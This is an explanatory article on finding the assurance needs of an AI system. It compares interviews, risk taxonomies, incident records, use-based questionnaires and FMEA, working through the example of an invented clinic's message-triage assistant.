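# Combining risk identification methods to find what an AI system needs assured

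## What an assurance need is and what it means to find them all

AI assurance is the work of finding, assessing and managing the risks of an AI system throughout its life, with evidence that other people can check. Developers do it while they build a system, buyers do it before they acquire one, and regulators use the results to decide whether to authorise a system's use. Much of the practice comes from older fields, such as machinery, aviation and medical devices, where engineers must show that a design is safe enough before anyone relies on it.

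*AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024), a white paper from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, defines the term as a process for discovering, assessing and managing risk so that a system benefits its stakeholders. Its definition of risk is broader than a safety engineer's would usually be, and includes performing poorly or wasting the time of the people the system serves, even if nobody is injured. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, uses "assurance" for the result of such a process: grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will do its job, within a defined scope, without unacceptable risk. On either definition, somebody must first work out what the evidence has to be about, because testing reveals nothing about a danger that none of the tests address.

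### From hazard to need

In an invented example, a clinic uses an AI assistant to sort patients' messages. One evening a patient writes that she has felt pressure in her chest since lunch, and the assistant rates the message routine. The potential harm is an untreated heart attack. Kapusta and colleagues define harm broadly, as an undesirable impact on individuals, property, the environment, society or the purpose the system serves. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, in this case the routine rating on an urgent message. A nurse might happen to open the message ten minutes later and prevent the harm, but if the clinic is short of staff and nobody reads routine messages until morning, the patient may die.

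A risk is a possible harm together with its severity and likelihood. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) gives the example of a skin cancer classifier. The hazard is that its training images under-represent some populations. When someone uses the classifier on non-white skin, it is more likely to label a cancer benign. Khlaaf grades this risk 2B on a grid from US military safety practice, where 2 is the second most severe of four classes and B the second most frequent of five.

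Khlaaf prefers to analyze hazards rather than breakdowns, because a system can do damage while meeting its specification, and because the path from one failed part to an accident is often hard to trace. The chest-pain message is one such case, since no component of the assistant has crashed and the software logs would show nothing unusual. Security specialists speak of threats, meaning events that could damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Khlaaf treats a threat as a kind of hazard, so "hazard" can cover both.

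Methods for finding hazards include interviewing staff, going through a checklist, and examining a design piece by piece. Each entry in a method's raw output is a finding. A nurse and an engineer may describe the same misrated message in different words, which makes two findings but one hazard, so the number of findings is a poor guide to the number of hazards.

An assurance need is a property or condition that someone must show to hold, because its absence may lead to a hazard or harm. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), MITRE's list of such needs, uses general headings such as "accurate" and treats an unmet need as a possible source of risk. Each heading has to be restated as a claim about the particular system being assured. Robbins and colleagues also call for a rationale for each need and for testable requirements.

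In the chest-pain example, the hazard is that the assistant rates an urgent message as routine. The clinic would like the assistant never to do this, but nobody can promise that of a statistical system. The clinic therefore sets a limit, and the assurance need is that the rate of missed urgent messages stays below that limit and that a test shows this.

Two words in that sentence still need precise definitions. "Urgent" has to mean what clinicians would call urgent without seeing the assistant's rating, or the test would compare the assistant with itself. "Rate" has to mean a share of the urgent messages. If the clinic receives 10,000 messages, 200 of them urgent, and the assistant misses six, it has missed 0.06% of all messages, which sounds excellent, but 3% of the urgent ones, which may be unacceptable.

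The limit also determines the size of the test. To show with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 1%, the clinic needs to test 299 urgent messages and find no misses, because 299 is the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05. This assumes that the test messages are independent of one another and typical of real ones. With one message in fifty urgent, clinicians would have to sort through about 15,000 messages to collect them.

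The same hazard can create another need, for instance that a nurse reads every message within a stated time, whatever its rating. Robbins and colleagues found this pattern in their pilot studies, where one bad outcome could stem from several assurance issues and one issue could lead to several bad outcomes.

### Where the search sits in MITRE's process

Robbins and colleagues divide assurance into four steps. A team completes them before deployment and repeats them until the system reaches the level of assurance the team wants.

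The first step is to discover assurance needs. The team breaks down the use case, the proposed AI solution and its expected effects. It considers the system's scope, intended use and foreseeable misuse, and how the system interacts with its surroundings and with other systems. The team can draw on known problems with similar systems, and use experts or data-driven models to identify needs nobody has yet considered. It should also note any conflicts between needs.

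The first step produces the opening part of an assurance plan, a document that stays with the system for the rest of its life. It records the activities, their resources and timelines, the people who carry out and approve each one, and the organisation's own AI policies. It also describes the problem, the system, its expected uses and their effects, and each assurance need with its rationale. In the pilots, this opening part was useful even on its own because it let stakeholders deal with problems early.

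In the second step, the team characterises and prioritises risks by roughly estimating their severity and likelihood from expert opinion, authoritative sources and preliminary tests. In the evaluation step, testers measure the risks on the algorithm, on the whole system, with users and in operation. Finally, the team manages the risks by avoiding, reducing, sharing or transferring each one, documenting what remains, and setting up monitoring and control of later changes.

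A need left off the initial list therefore goes unranked, untested and unmitigated unless a later step happens to reveal it. To allow for this, Robbins and colleagues want discovery to continue throughout, and in a pilot with a healthcare robot they repeated the process on the completed system. Even so, testers tend to focus on what the plan covers.

In a single sentence, Robbins and colleagues propose that teams can also combine common risk identification methods from the literature, with "comprehensive identification of assurance needs" as the ultimate purpose. They do not name the methods or explain how to merge the results, although two methods will often produce overlapping or conflicting lists and the assurance plan needs a single one. The white paper builds on established standards for risk management and functional safety, and for the second step it cites a guide to risk assessment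 from the US standards institute NIST. Readers can look for methods in these sources, but Robbins and colleagues do not say which to use.

Kapusta and colleagues, whose lead author also worked on the MITRE paper, intentionally leave the choice of methods open. They require risk assessment techniques, let the developer select them, and mention IEC 31010, an international standard with guidance on that selection. This freedom is reasonable because a drone and a booking system call for different analyses. But a scenario in their paper is a good argument for combining methods deliberately. Penetration testers check a robot for familiar software vulnerabilities while a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group considers that a doctored sensor input could make the robot move dangerously, so the robot passes both reviews. Differences in vocabulary add to the problem.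 Safety engineers talk about hazards and mishaps, security staff talk about threats and exploits, and ethics or legal offices may use other terms.

### Two meanings of "comprehensive"

A team that calls its search comprehensive may mean that it considered every item on some known list, or that it found every hazard the system has. Anyone can check the first claim by looking for a recorded answer beside each entry on the list. Ward and colleagues use "comprehensive" in roughly this sense when they synthesise about 50 existing frameworks and reports into one set of needs. The second claim is much harder to check, because checking it directly would require a complete inventory of the system's hazards, which is what the team is searching for.

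Coverage is the share of the hazards that really exist which a method, or a set of methods, finds. With *F* for the real hazards found and *N* for all the hazards that exist,

coverage = *F* / *N*.

The team knows *F*, more or less, but not *N*. If it has found 40 hazards, its coverage is 80% when *N* is 50 and 20% when *N* is 200, and its records look the same in both cases. One accident from an unlisted hazard refutes a claim of full coverage, but a year without accidents doesn't confirm it. *N* also depends on how finely the team divides hazards. The misrated urgent message is one hazard, or a dozen if chest pain, signs of stroke and so on each count separately, so coverage is only comparable between searches that divide hazards equally finely. Coverage also doesn't account for severity, since a search could find 39 minor hazards out of 40 and miss the lethal one.

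Working through a list is a good protection against forgetting, but it is weak evidence that every need has been found. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025) says that taxonomies, which are organised lists of kinds of risk, collect and define risks adequately but give little or no guidance on which ones matter for a particular use. Khlaaf makes a similar criticism of catalogues of the harms of machine learning models. The clinic's team, for example, could reach the entry "accurate", note that the assistant agrees with the nurses on 98% of messages, and tick the box. But with 200 urgent messages in 10,000, an assistant that rated every message routine would get the same score.

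### Why coverage is hard to reach with AI

Engineers in older fields do not know *N* either, and Khlaaf describes finding all the hazards as a common challenge of any hazard analysis. Machine learning makes this harder in a few ways.

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rule that rates a message as urgent, and a reviewer can read the rule and look for cases it misses. The clinic's assistant has no such rule. Its ratings come from a model that learned from text, and Khlaaf points out that the design of such a model determines how it learns but not what it will learn. A reviewer could study the entire design and still not know how the model would rate a message from a patient who calls her chest pain "a bit of tightness, probably nothing". Kapusta and colleagues add that small changes to an input can produce chaotic changes in the output, that there is typically no formal theory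 to guarantee behaviour, and that testers cannot try every condition.

Open-ended use also increases the number of possible risks. Many AI models have no defined purpose when developers release them, and Khlaaf argues that this makes their risks intractable to evaluate, because each application brings its own. Aviation authorities avoid this problem by certifying particular aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general. Khlaaf proposes describing the conditions under which an AI system is supposed to work, which developers of self-driving cars call an operational design domain, and looking for hazards under those conditions.

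That makes the search finite but still large. Khlaaf sorts the conditions into application, users, points of attack or interaction, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and assets, and asks assessors to consider how the entries interact. For a single application, the main entries alone under the other four headings (8, 6, 19 and 7) give 6,384 combinations. No team will think seriously about each one, so even with the domain fixed, somebody has to decide where to look.

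The system also changes after release. Developers retrain models, some models keep learning in use, and the people and data around them change. For this reason, Kapusta and colleagues make assurance conditional on continued monitoring and reassessment. In a coverage estimate, *N* therefore applies to the system on a particular date. A team might find 45 of 50 hazards in March, but by September the system might have 60, of which the team's list includes at most 45.

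### The example: a clinic's messaging assistant

The invented clinic is a primary care practice. *Risk Discovery Protocol for AI Assurance* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), MITRE's interview guide, begins with the problem, the workflow, the type of algorithm, the points where people are involved and the hoped-for effects, and the clinic is easy to describe in that order.

The clinic has about 9,000 patients, who send it about 200 messages a day. Two nurses answer them, and replies were taking two days. So the clinic bought an AI assistant that reads each message and the patient's record, rates the message's urgency, drafts a reply, and books an appointment if one seems necessary. The clinic hopes that urgent messages will reach a nurse within minutes and that other patients will get an answer the same day.

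Patients write through an online portal. Ordinary software called the connector collects each message, pulls extracts from the patient's record and adds a page of instructions that the practice manager wrote. It sends all this to a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to generate text. The clinic did not train the model. An outside company hosts it and replaces it with newer versions from time to time. The model returns a rating (urgent, same day or routine), a draft reply and sometimes a request to the clinic's calendar.

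| From | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Patient, or a relative writing for the patient | Portal | Message in free text |
| Portal | Connector | Message, patient's identity, time of sending |
| Patient record | Connector | Diagnoses, medicines, allergies, notes of recent visits |
| Practice manager | Connector | Written instructions for the assistant |
| Connector | Language model | Message, record extracts and instructions, as one text |
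| Language model | Nurse's screen | Urgency rating and draft reply |
| Language model | Calendar | Appointment request with reason, length and time |
| Nurse | Patient | Approved reply |
| Model company | Language model | New versions |

Besides the patients and the two nurses, the people involved are the doctors who see patients with appointments, a receptionist who enters telephone bookings in the same calendar, the practice manager, and the medical director, who is responsible for the clinic's use of the assistant. The model company's engineers have no direct contact with the patients.

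A nurse works through an on-screen list of messages in order of urgency. She sees each message with its rating and draft reply, and she can change the rating and edit, discard or approve the draft. No reply goes out without her approval. However, the assistant enters bookings in the calendar without her approval, and the patient receives a confirmation at once.

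## Interviews, checklists and past incidents

By interviewing people, working through a checklist or reading about past incidents, a team can learn a good deal about what could go wrong with the clinic's assistant before anyone has a detailed design. The nurses know which messages are hard to sort, researchers have compiled long lists of the harms AI causes, and other organisations have had trouble with similar systems.

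Asking a few experienced people is a sensible start, but they forget things. Safety engineering always assumes that people make mistakes, as Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*. Practitioners therefore both hire specialists who can relate a new situation to the literature and earlier incidents, and go over lists of known sources of risk.

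### MITRE's interview protocol

The *Risk Discovery Protocol for AI Assurance* combines all of these aids in one scripted interview. Ward and colleagues wrote it for MITRE's AI Assurance and Discovery Lab, where it is the first step for anyone who brings in a project. The interview takes about six hours over two days. The lab's staff interview the "stakeholder", the person or group with the assurance concerns, who may invite colleagues. Suppose the clinic sends its practice manager, its medical director and one of the two nurses.

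The interview has four phases. In UNDERSTAND, the interviewers describe the system much as the clinic has already described its assistant, and add the sector, the kind of task the AI performs and how mature the system is. They repeat the answers to the open questions in the stakeholder's own words, so that the stakeholder can correct them. The most revealing question for the clinic is where humans are "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, which roughly means taking part in each decision, supervising, or having no role. The nurse is in the loop for replies, but nobody is in the loop for bookings.

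In IDENTIFY, the interviewers ask which assurance needs worry the stakeholder most, and why. They then ask about needs the stakeholder has already dealt with, because a solved problem can return, and about issues that might arise after release even if the system works as intended. For each need, they note whether the reason comes from direct observation, an incident review, intuition, policy, an order from above, habit, or other people's research. This helps later, since something the nurse has seen happen deserves more weight than something the clinic has always worried about. The medical director names missed urgent messages. The practice manager names outages and an early problem with badly formatted drafts that the clinic has since fixed. It is wise for the interviewers to record the fixed problem too, because an outside company can replace the model at any time.

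So far the interview has produced only what the participants think of unprompted, so DISCOVER then prompts them for more. The interviewers present MITRE's AI Assurance Landscape, a diagram with "trustworthy AI" at the top, 11 categories of need below it and 66 specific needs below those. They and the stakeholder match each concern from the previous phase to at least one specific need. Next the interviewers present similar past cases, three at most to avoid overload, and ask whether the needs from those cases apply. Then they go through the categories one at a time and ask whether any unmentioned need is a concern, or at least relevant. Finally they ask whether the stakeholder has a need that the Landscape lacks.

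| Category | What a system in this category does | Specific needs |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity-enabled | Meets technical and scientific standards | Reliable; transparent; sustainable; data integrity and quality; model and system integrity; scientific and engineering integrity; collaboration and communication |
| Effective | Achieves the intended results | Accurate; adaptive; goal-driven; reliable; resilient; robust; collaboration and communication |
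| Secure | Resists unauthorised activity | Availability; confidentiality; integrity; fewer threats and vulnerabilities; resilient |
| Governable | Operates under rules and processes for oversight | Compliance; legal responsibility; oversight and regulation; protection of system assets; reduced liability; transparent |
| Safe | Avoids endangering life, health, property or the environment | Reduced harm; reliable; resilient |
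| Accountable | Leaves someone answerable to users and affected people | Auditable; responsible; feedback and redress; traceable; transparent |
| Private | Protects autonomy and dignity when handling information | Confidentiality; consent; data protection; transparent |
| Interpretable | Makes its workings and outputs meaningful to people | Clear; comprehensible; explainable; justifiable; collaboration and communication; transparent |
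| Equitable | Reduces disparities between people and groups | Accessible; inclusive; non-discriminatory; participatory; transparent; unbiased |
| Human-empowered | Builds on human abilities and serves human goals | Goal-driven; responsive; human awareness; human control; human judgment; human-machine teaming; usable; collaboration and communication |
| Civil | Fits social norms and the public good | Workforce development; environmentally responsible; fair; goal-driven; participatory; human values, rights and ethics; less false or manipulative information; sustainable; transparent |

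The 66 entries have only 49 different names. "Transparent" appears in seven categories, each time with a note on what it means there. Under "private" it is about telling people how the system uses their data, and under "equitable" it is about disclosing differences in treatment. If the stakeholder picks a need that appears more than once, the interviewers also go through its other entries.

Ward and colleagues intend the Landscape to supplement an organisation's own framework, and they map its entries onto other frameworks, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. That framework has seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as "safe" and "privacy-enhanced", and four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The Landscape also includes the need for a system to be "responsive", meaning that people can question it and promptly get an answer. This need has no counterpart in the NIST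 mapping, so a team that used only NIST's headings might never think about it.

### Three findings from the clinic's interview

The word "confidentiality", in the "private" category, reminds the nurse of a letter that the clinic once posted in the wrong envelope. She asks whether a draft reply could contain something about another patient. Nobody in the room can say how this would happen, but they can't rule it out, because the language model receives extracts from patient records. The interviewers write down finding L1: a reply reveals another patient's data.

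The "equitable" category includes the needs "non-discriminatory" and "unbiased". The nurse says that patients who write in a second language often describe serious symptoms in mild or unusual words, and that she and her colleague have learned to phone them. The clinic has never checked whether the assistant handles these messages well. Finding L2 is that urgency ratings are worse for patients writing in a second language.

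L2 would be easy to overlook in a test of overall accuracy. Suppose that 30 of the 200 urgent messages came from patients writing in a second language, and that four of the assistant's six misses were among those 30. The assistant would then have missed 13% of these patients' urgent messages and about 1% of everyone else's, but only 3% overall. The assurance need therefore has to set a separate limit for each group. By the calculation for the original need, 30 messages are far too few to show a miss rate below 1%.

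Finding L3 comes from "human awareness", which Ward and colleagues define as people knowing when they are interacting with an AI or when one affects them. Replies go out under a nurse's name, and the practice manager realises that patients do not know a machine drafted them. An engineer looking for faults would probably not report this, because every component is working as intended. Whether it is a problem depends on what the clinic owes its patients, and a list that includes rights and social norms is a good way to prompt people to consider this.

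The clinic knows more about some findings than others. The manager can confirm L3 by looking at a reply in the portal. L2 is a suspicion that a test could confirm or rule out. For L1, the clinic fears a leak but hasn't identified how one could happen, so it needs to examine how the connector and the model handle records before it can say how likely a leak is.

### How the interview ranks needs

In PRIORITIZE, the interviewers help the stakeholder put the needs in order. If there are ten or more, the stakeholder first ranks about six from most to least concerning, and the interviewers delete the rest from the working list. For each remaining need, the interviewers ask for the worst credible impact of leaving it unmet. The stakeholder rates that impact's severity and likelihood on one of two scales and gives reasons for both ratings.

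| Level | Severity | Likelihood per year | Likelihood per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Several severe or catastrophic impacts | More than 100 times | Every use |
| High | Severe or catastrophic impact | 10 to 100 times | Between 1 in 10 and every use |
| Moderate | Serious impact | 1 to 10 times | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| Low | Limited impact | Between once in 10 years and once a year | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
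| Very low | Negligible impact | Less than once in 10 years | Less than 1 in 1,000 |

The interviewers look up the impact and likelihood ratings in a risk matrix, a grid from NIST's guide to risk assessment. A very severe impact with low likelihood, for example, counts as a moderate risk. The stakeholder also says what level of risk they would accept for that need. If the risk is moderate and the stakeholder would accept only a low one, the need moves up the list.

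The stakeholder and the interviewers then agree on an order for the system as it is. If the system is not yet in use, they repeat the exercise for after deployment, and the interviewers ask whether end users might have different concerns from the stakeholder. Finally, the interviewers ask what advice the stakeholder would give to others with a similar system.

All this goes into a six-part Priority Report. The first two parts are a summary of the project and the list of needs. The next three contain the worst credible impacts, their severity and likelihood, and the resulting risks beside the acceptable ones. The last part contains recommendations, with a justification for the order and suggestions for meeting each need.

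### What the protocol can lose

The needs are cut to six before anyone has rated severity or likelihood. A stakeholder with nine needs can rate all nine, while one with ten will usually rate about six, so finding one more need can mean rating three fewer. Ward and colleagues tell interviewers to remind the stakeholder of the effects of leaving a need unmet, but also of its urgency, its relevance at the current stage, the resources available and conflicts with other needs, so the ranking is a single overall impression of all these things.

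The interviewers also hide the columns that describe each need before the stakeholder ranks the needs, to avoid arguments over wording. The stakeholder sees only each need's category and name. This saves time but removes the details that made a need alarming.

Suppose the clinic ends up with 11 needs and the nurse is on duty during the second session. The practice manager and the medical director see the words "equitable: non-discriminatory", cannot remember a complaint about discrimination, and rank the need eighth, so it drops off the list. If they had rated L2, the worst credible impact might have been that several patients with serious symptoms waited overnight because they had written in a second language. Very high severity and low likelihood make that a moderate risk. The medical director would accept at most a low risk, so L2 would have been near the top.

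The Priority Report includes a picture of the Landscape in which the interviewers colour the needs that are relevant but not a priority, so "non-discriminatory" would still appear as a coloured word without a rating. With little extra effort, the clinic could improve on this by keeping the full list with its descriptions and, before cutting the list, asking whether failing to meet each need could kill or seriously injure someone. Rating every need in full would be safer still, but would take more of the stakeholder's time.

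The choice of likelihood scale can also distort the order of priorities. At 200 messages a day and 250 working days a year, the clinic's assistant handles 50,000 messages a year. A harm that occurs once in 2,000 messages happens 25 times a year, which is "high" on the yearly scale. A harm that occurs once in 100,000 messages happens every other year, which is "low" on the yearly scale. Both are "very low" on the per-use scale. Ward and colleagues accept that ratings from the two scales are not directly comparable, but expect the order of priorities to be similar. For a busy system the order may differ, because the per-use scale can give the same rating to harms that differ greatly in yearly frequency, so the clinic should use the yearly scale.

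Rating only the worst credible impact also misses frequent but less serious problems. For a poorly worded draft, the stakeholder might rate a dangerous misunderstanding that happens once in ten years. The rating would not reflect the hundreds of patients who write back each year because they did not understand the reply.

The past cases offer limited help. When Ward and colleagues published the protocol in October 2024, the repository of cases was still planned, and would grow as stakeholders completed the interview. Until it had more than 25 cases, staff were to pick similar ones by hand or by matching the sector, application area and type of algorithm. Judging by the lab's five pilot studies, which Robbins and colleagues list, such matches would be rough for the clinic. The closest by sector would be a microscope with augmented reality and a mobile robot for healthcare, and the closest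 by kind of data would be a tool for searching policies, but none of these involves patients describing symptoms.

Everything else the interviews find depends on who attends. The clinic found L2 because a nurse with the right experience came to the session, but patients, who could have said most about L3, were not there. Ward and colleagues don't estimate what share of a system's needs the interviews find, so nobody can say how often attendance makes a difference.

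### Risk taxonomies

The Landscape lists good properties, but a person who has nothing to say about "transparent" may have plenty to say about false information. Risk taxonomies supply prompts of that kind. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of 1,725 risks they extracted from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. They sort the risks by effect into seven domains, including discrimination, privacy, misinformation and weapons development, and by cause: whether a human or an AI brings the risk about, whether intentionally, and whether before or after deployment.

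According to its *Repository Update* (2025), the MIT AI Risk Repository grew from about 770 categories of risk, drawn from 43 frameworks, in its first version (August 2024) to more than 1,700 in its fourth (December 2025). Slattery and colleagues built the database partly because different authors use different words for the same concern, so a team should not treat the latest total as an estimate of *N*, the number of distinct hazards that exist.

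The clinic cannot discuss 1,725 entries either. It could go through the 24 subdomains of the repository's seven domains, ask how each might arise at the clinic, and open the individual entries only where someone has an answer. The privacy and discrimination domains would lead to L1 and L2.

The classification by cause helps a team look deeper into a finding it already has. For L1, everyone at the clinic had pictured an AI leaking data by accident after deployment. The classification also covers accidental human causes before deployment. For example, the practice manager, who wrote the assistant's instructions, could have pasted in a real reply as an example of good style without removing the patient's name and diagnosis. The model might then repeat those details to someone else. She can check the instructions for this in a minute.

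Statistics on the repository's first version suggest that teams should look beyond development. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reports that 65% of the risks arise during deployment and 10% during development, and that 51% come from AI systems and 34% from humans. These are shares of entries in published frameworks, so they reflect what authors have written about, not how often harm occurs. In the same article, Neil Thompson, one of the repository's authors, calls it "a comprehensive checklist" and says his group plans to use it to find gaps in how organisations respond to risk.

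Gipiškis and colleagues wrote their catalogue, which covers general-purpose AI, to also serve as a checklist. It lists "risk sources", roughly what other standards call hazards, along with measures for managing them and ways those measures can fail. These failures are useful to consider at the clinic, where almost everyone's confidence rests on the nurse's approval of each reply. If she is tired and approves drafts without reading them, her approval no longer gives that protection. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that their catalogue is not exhaustive and that nobody should assume a list derived from it is.

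A single list can leave out a large share of risks, though the amount varies by list. When MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) announced the first version of the repository, it reported that the most thorough framework overlooked about 30% of the risks found across all the frameworks. A team using that framework would have missed an even larger share of all risks if the frameworks together left any out.

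Combining lists reduces that problem, and the repository is a convenient way to do it. But a combined list still contains only what at least one author observed or predicted, usually in general terms. The clinic's receptionist and AI assistant put bookings into the same calendar without seeing each other's reasons. A general taxonomy might have an entry about poor coordination between people and AI, which could remind someone to look at the calendar. But the hazards of this particular arrangement are not in any database, so a team has to work them out from the design.

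### Records of past incidents

An incident report has an advantage over a taxonomy entry because it describes a sequence of events in a real organisation, including the steps that nobody had thought of. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the group behind the repository, runs an AI Incident Tracker that classifies reported incidents by categories including risk domain, cause, type and severity of harm, the people affected and the alleged developer. A team can use these categories to find incidents involving systems like its own, then ask whether each step could happen to it too.

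The update from the MIT AI Risk Repository includes summaries of two studies that built taxonomies from incidents. Li and colleagues (2025) classified 499 publicly reported incidents with generative AI by the type of harm, how it came about and who suffered it. Stanley and Lettie (2024), at MITRE, built their taxonomy from 135 real incidents with chatbots and similar language models, and linked the risks to mitigations. The second study is closer to the clinic's assistant, which uses the same kind of model, although a nurse stands between it and the patient.

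Incident records contain only what somebody noticed, traced to an AI system and reported. A patient who receives a stranger's diagnosis will notice at once and probably complain, so leaks like L1 have a fair chance of getting into a database. L2 is harder to notice, because a patient whose message waits overnight sees only her own delay, and no one discovers the pattern without comparing groups of patients. L3 is nearly invisible because the people it affects do not know that an AI was involved. A search that found no incidents like L2 or L3 would therefore be very weak evidence that they are rare.

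The number of incidents is also a poor guide to likelihood. Nobody knows how many times people used the systems behind the 499 reports, so there is no way to calculate an incident rate. Publicity skews the count too, because journalists write about strange failures more readily than ordinary ones, and organisations have reasons to keep quiet. MITRE plans to partly address organisations' reluctance to report. According to Robbins and colleagues, the lab's knowledge base will take in anonymised incidents from the community around ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of threats to AI systems.

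### Starting from the intended use

Interviews depend on memory, and long lists leave the team to decide which entries matter. A few researchers have tried to derive the relevant risks from what a system is for. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, divide an AI system into six parts: the domain, the specific use, the context, the training data, the model and the prompt. For the clinic, these are healthcare, sorting and answering patients' messages, the people who send and read them, the model company's data, its model, and the text that the connector sends. They argue that a team should look for risks in every part and let the use determine which ones matter. They also argue that the team should question the people who know each part at the stage when they know it, and explain the risks to people unfamiliar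 with them.

To show how this might work, they chose five risks from IBM's AI Risk Atlas: hallucination (a model producing false statements), toxic output, prompt injection (an attacker hiding instructions in the text that a model reads), restrictions on the model's use, and personal information in data. Five researchers with five to nine years' experience of AI risks, including one author of the paper, stated 14 conditions under which the risks deserve attention. For example, if the input includes content from people, it may contain instructions that make the model generate falsehoods.

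Piorkowski and colleagues turned the conditions into questions, grouped in three questionnaires. A product owner or another non-specialist can answer the first when defining the use. Data scientists answer one of the others when they obtain a model and the other when they build the application. Certain combinations of answers flag a "potential risk", which reviewers then examine. If a model's developers have not documented whether they screened the training data for toxic material, Piorkowski and colleagues would flag toxic output as a potential risk, because nothing shows that the risk is absent.

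The clinic's practice manager could have answered the first questionnaire before buying anything. Patients write the input, and that alone raises the question of prompt injection. Piorkowski and colleagues also note that if a use requires people to enter personal information, a team can infer privacy risks before choosing a model. With that inference, the clinic would have started looking into L1 months earlier, without relying on a nurse's memory of a misdirected letter.

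A team can also reuse its answers about parts that have not changed. When the model company releases a new version, the clinic could concentrate on the questions about the model. It would have to be careful with risks that arise from two parts together, such as L2, which depends on both how the model handles unusual phrasing and who the clinic's patients are. A new model or a change in the patient population could make L2 better or worse.

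Piorkowski and colleagues work through an example with five risks and an imaginary question-answering assistant at a tourist attraction, but they present no field test. They also leave out risks that do not belong to any part of the system, such as effects on jobs, communities and the environment. They mention a study by Herdel and colleagues that uses language models to help people imagine uses and risks, and a system by Wang and colleagues that shows people possible risks while they write prompts. Piorkowski and colleagues think no existing technique yet produces a set of risks for a fully described use.

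None of the five risks in the example concerns unequal urgency ratings or whether patients know who wrote to them, so the questionnaires would have missed L2 and L3. The clinic could add its own condition, for instance that if a model drafts any part of a message to a patient, the patient may wrongly believe a person wrote it. But someone at the clinic would have to think of L3 before they could write that condition.

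## Failure modes and deviations: FMEA, HAZOP and structured what-if

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) and the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), a team that knows how a system fits together goes through the design one piece at a time. It asks the same questions about every piece, including the ones nobody worries about, so it does not have to rely on someone remembering a hazard. Turner (2019), in *Risk Assessing the Risk Identification Process*, groups FMEA and HAZOP in one family of reviews. In these reviews, a small team from several disciplines meets with a facilitator, repeats a set of questions for each part of the design, and records hazards, safeguards and recommended actions line by line on a worksheet.

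The clinic can work from its table of what passes between the parts of its assistant. Suppose its team is a nurse, the practice manager and the technician who looks after the connector.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers developed FMEA for mechanical and electrical equipment, as Teikari (2014) explains in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, a review of methods for nuclear plant instrumentation and control systems. In an FMEA, a team lists the functions of each part of the system and the ways each function can go wrong, called failure modes. For each failure mode, the team records its effect, its cause, and any controls that might reveal it.

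The team also scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A detection score of 10 means that the controls will almost certainly miss the failure, so a high score is bad on all three scales. Multiplying the scores gives the risk priority number, or RPN:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection.

The team then works on the failure modes with the highest numbers first.

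One function of the clinic's language model is to rate the urgency of each message. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), a study of image generators, sorts the failures of a function into four types that the clinic can use as prompts. The function can be lost, so that a message gets no rating. It can work partially, so that some urgent messages are rated too low. It can go too far, so that trivial messages are rated urgent and the nurse stops trusting the ratings. It can also do something unintended, such as placing angry messages above calm ones.

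The prompt about partial function leads to finding F1, in which the assistant rates an urgent message as routine. The medical director had already named this danger in the interview, but the worksheet also requires the team to look for a cause and a control. One cause could be a patient who plays down her chest pain. The only control is a nurse who reads the routine messages in time.

The clinic's team could easily rely too much on that nurse. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) recommends ignoring existing safeguards in the first round so that they do not bias the analysis. The team would first assume that nobody rereads routine messages, then ask how often the nurse would catch the error.

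### The defect of the risk priority number

Suppose the clinic's worksheet contains these two rows.

| Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1: the assistant rates an urgent message routine | Treatment starts too late and the patient may die | 10 | 4 | 6 | 240 |
| A reply contains words that the patient does not understand | The patient writes back to ask | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

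The two failures have the same RPN, so it gives the team no reason to start with F1. But suppose that an occurrence score of 4 means 0.06% of messages and a score of 8 means 1.2%. The clinic handles 50,000 messages a year, so it can expect 30 missed urgent messages and 600 confusing replies. If a detection score of 6 means that the nurse fails to catch the error in time once in 20 cases, the missed messages will put one or two patients a year in serious danger, while the confusing replies will lead to about 600 extra messages.

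The tie comes from multiplying ranks as if they were quantities. On the occurrence scale in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, rank 1 means a frequency below 0.01% and rank 10 means a frequency above 5%. The top frequency is at least 500 times the bottom one, but its rank is only ten times as high. Similarly, a death ranked 10 for severity is not three and a third times as bad as a confusing letter ranked 3.

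Ties are also common. Three scores from 1 to 10 have 1,000 combinations but only 120 different products, and 18 of the combinations give 240. The clinic can avoid most of the problem by sorting failure modes by severity first and using the other two scores only to order failures of similar severity. Where it has real frequencies, it should use them instead of ranks. Even then, many of the figures will be guesses by experienced people, because teams usually do an FMEA before there is much data on failures.

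### FMEA on machine learning systems

The image generator study is a detailed example of FMEA on a machine learning system. The researchers interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such generators and held workshops with 15 artists. They then listed 22 failure modes for preparing the training data, 14 for combining the model with filters in a product, and 11 for an artist's use of the product. The lead researcher needed 10 to 12 hours to analyse each of these stages.

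Twelve of the 22 failure modes in the first stage had clear social or ethical implications, although the researchers had not adapted FMEA to look for these. In one that was new to them, a filter that removes non-English text from the training data might also remove new English words, or words that only certain social groups use, so the generator would serve artists from those groups badly. They found this by examining the filtering step, without any details of the model itself.

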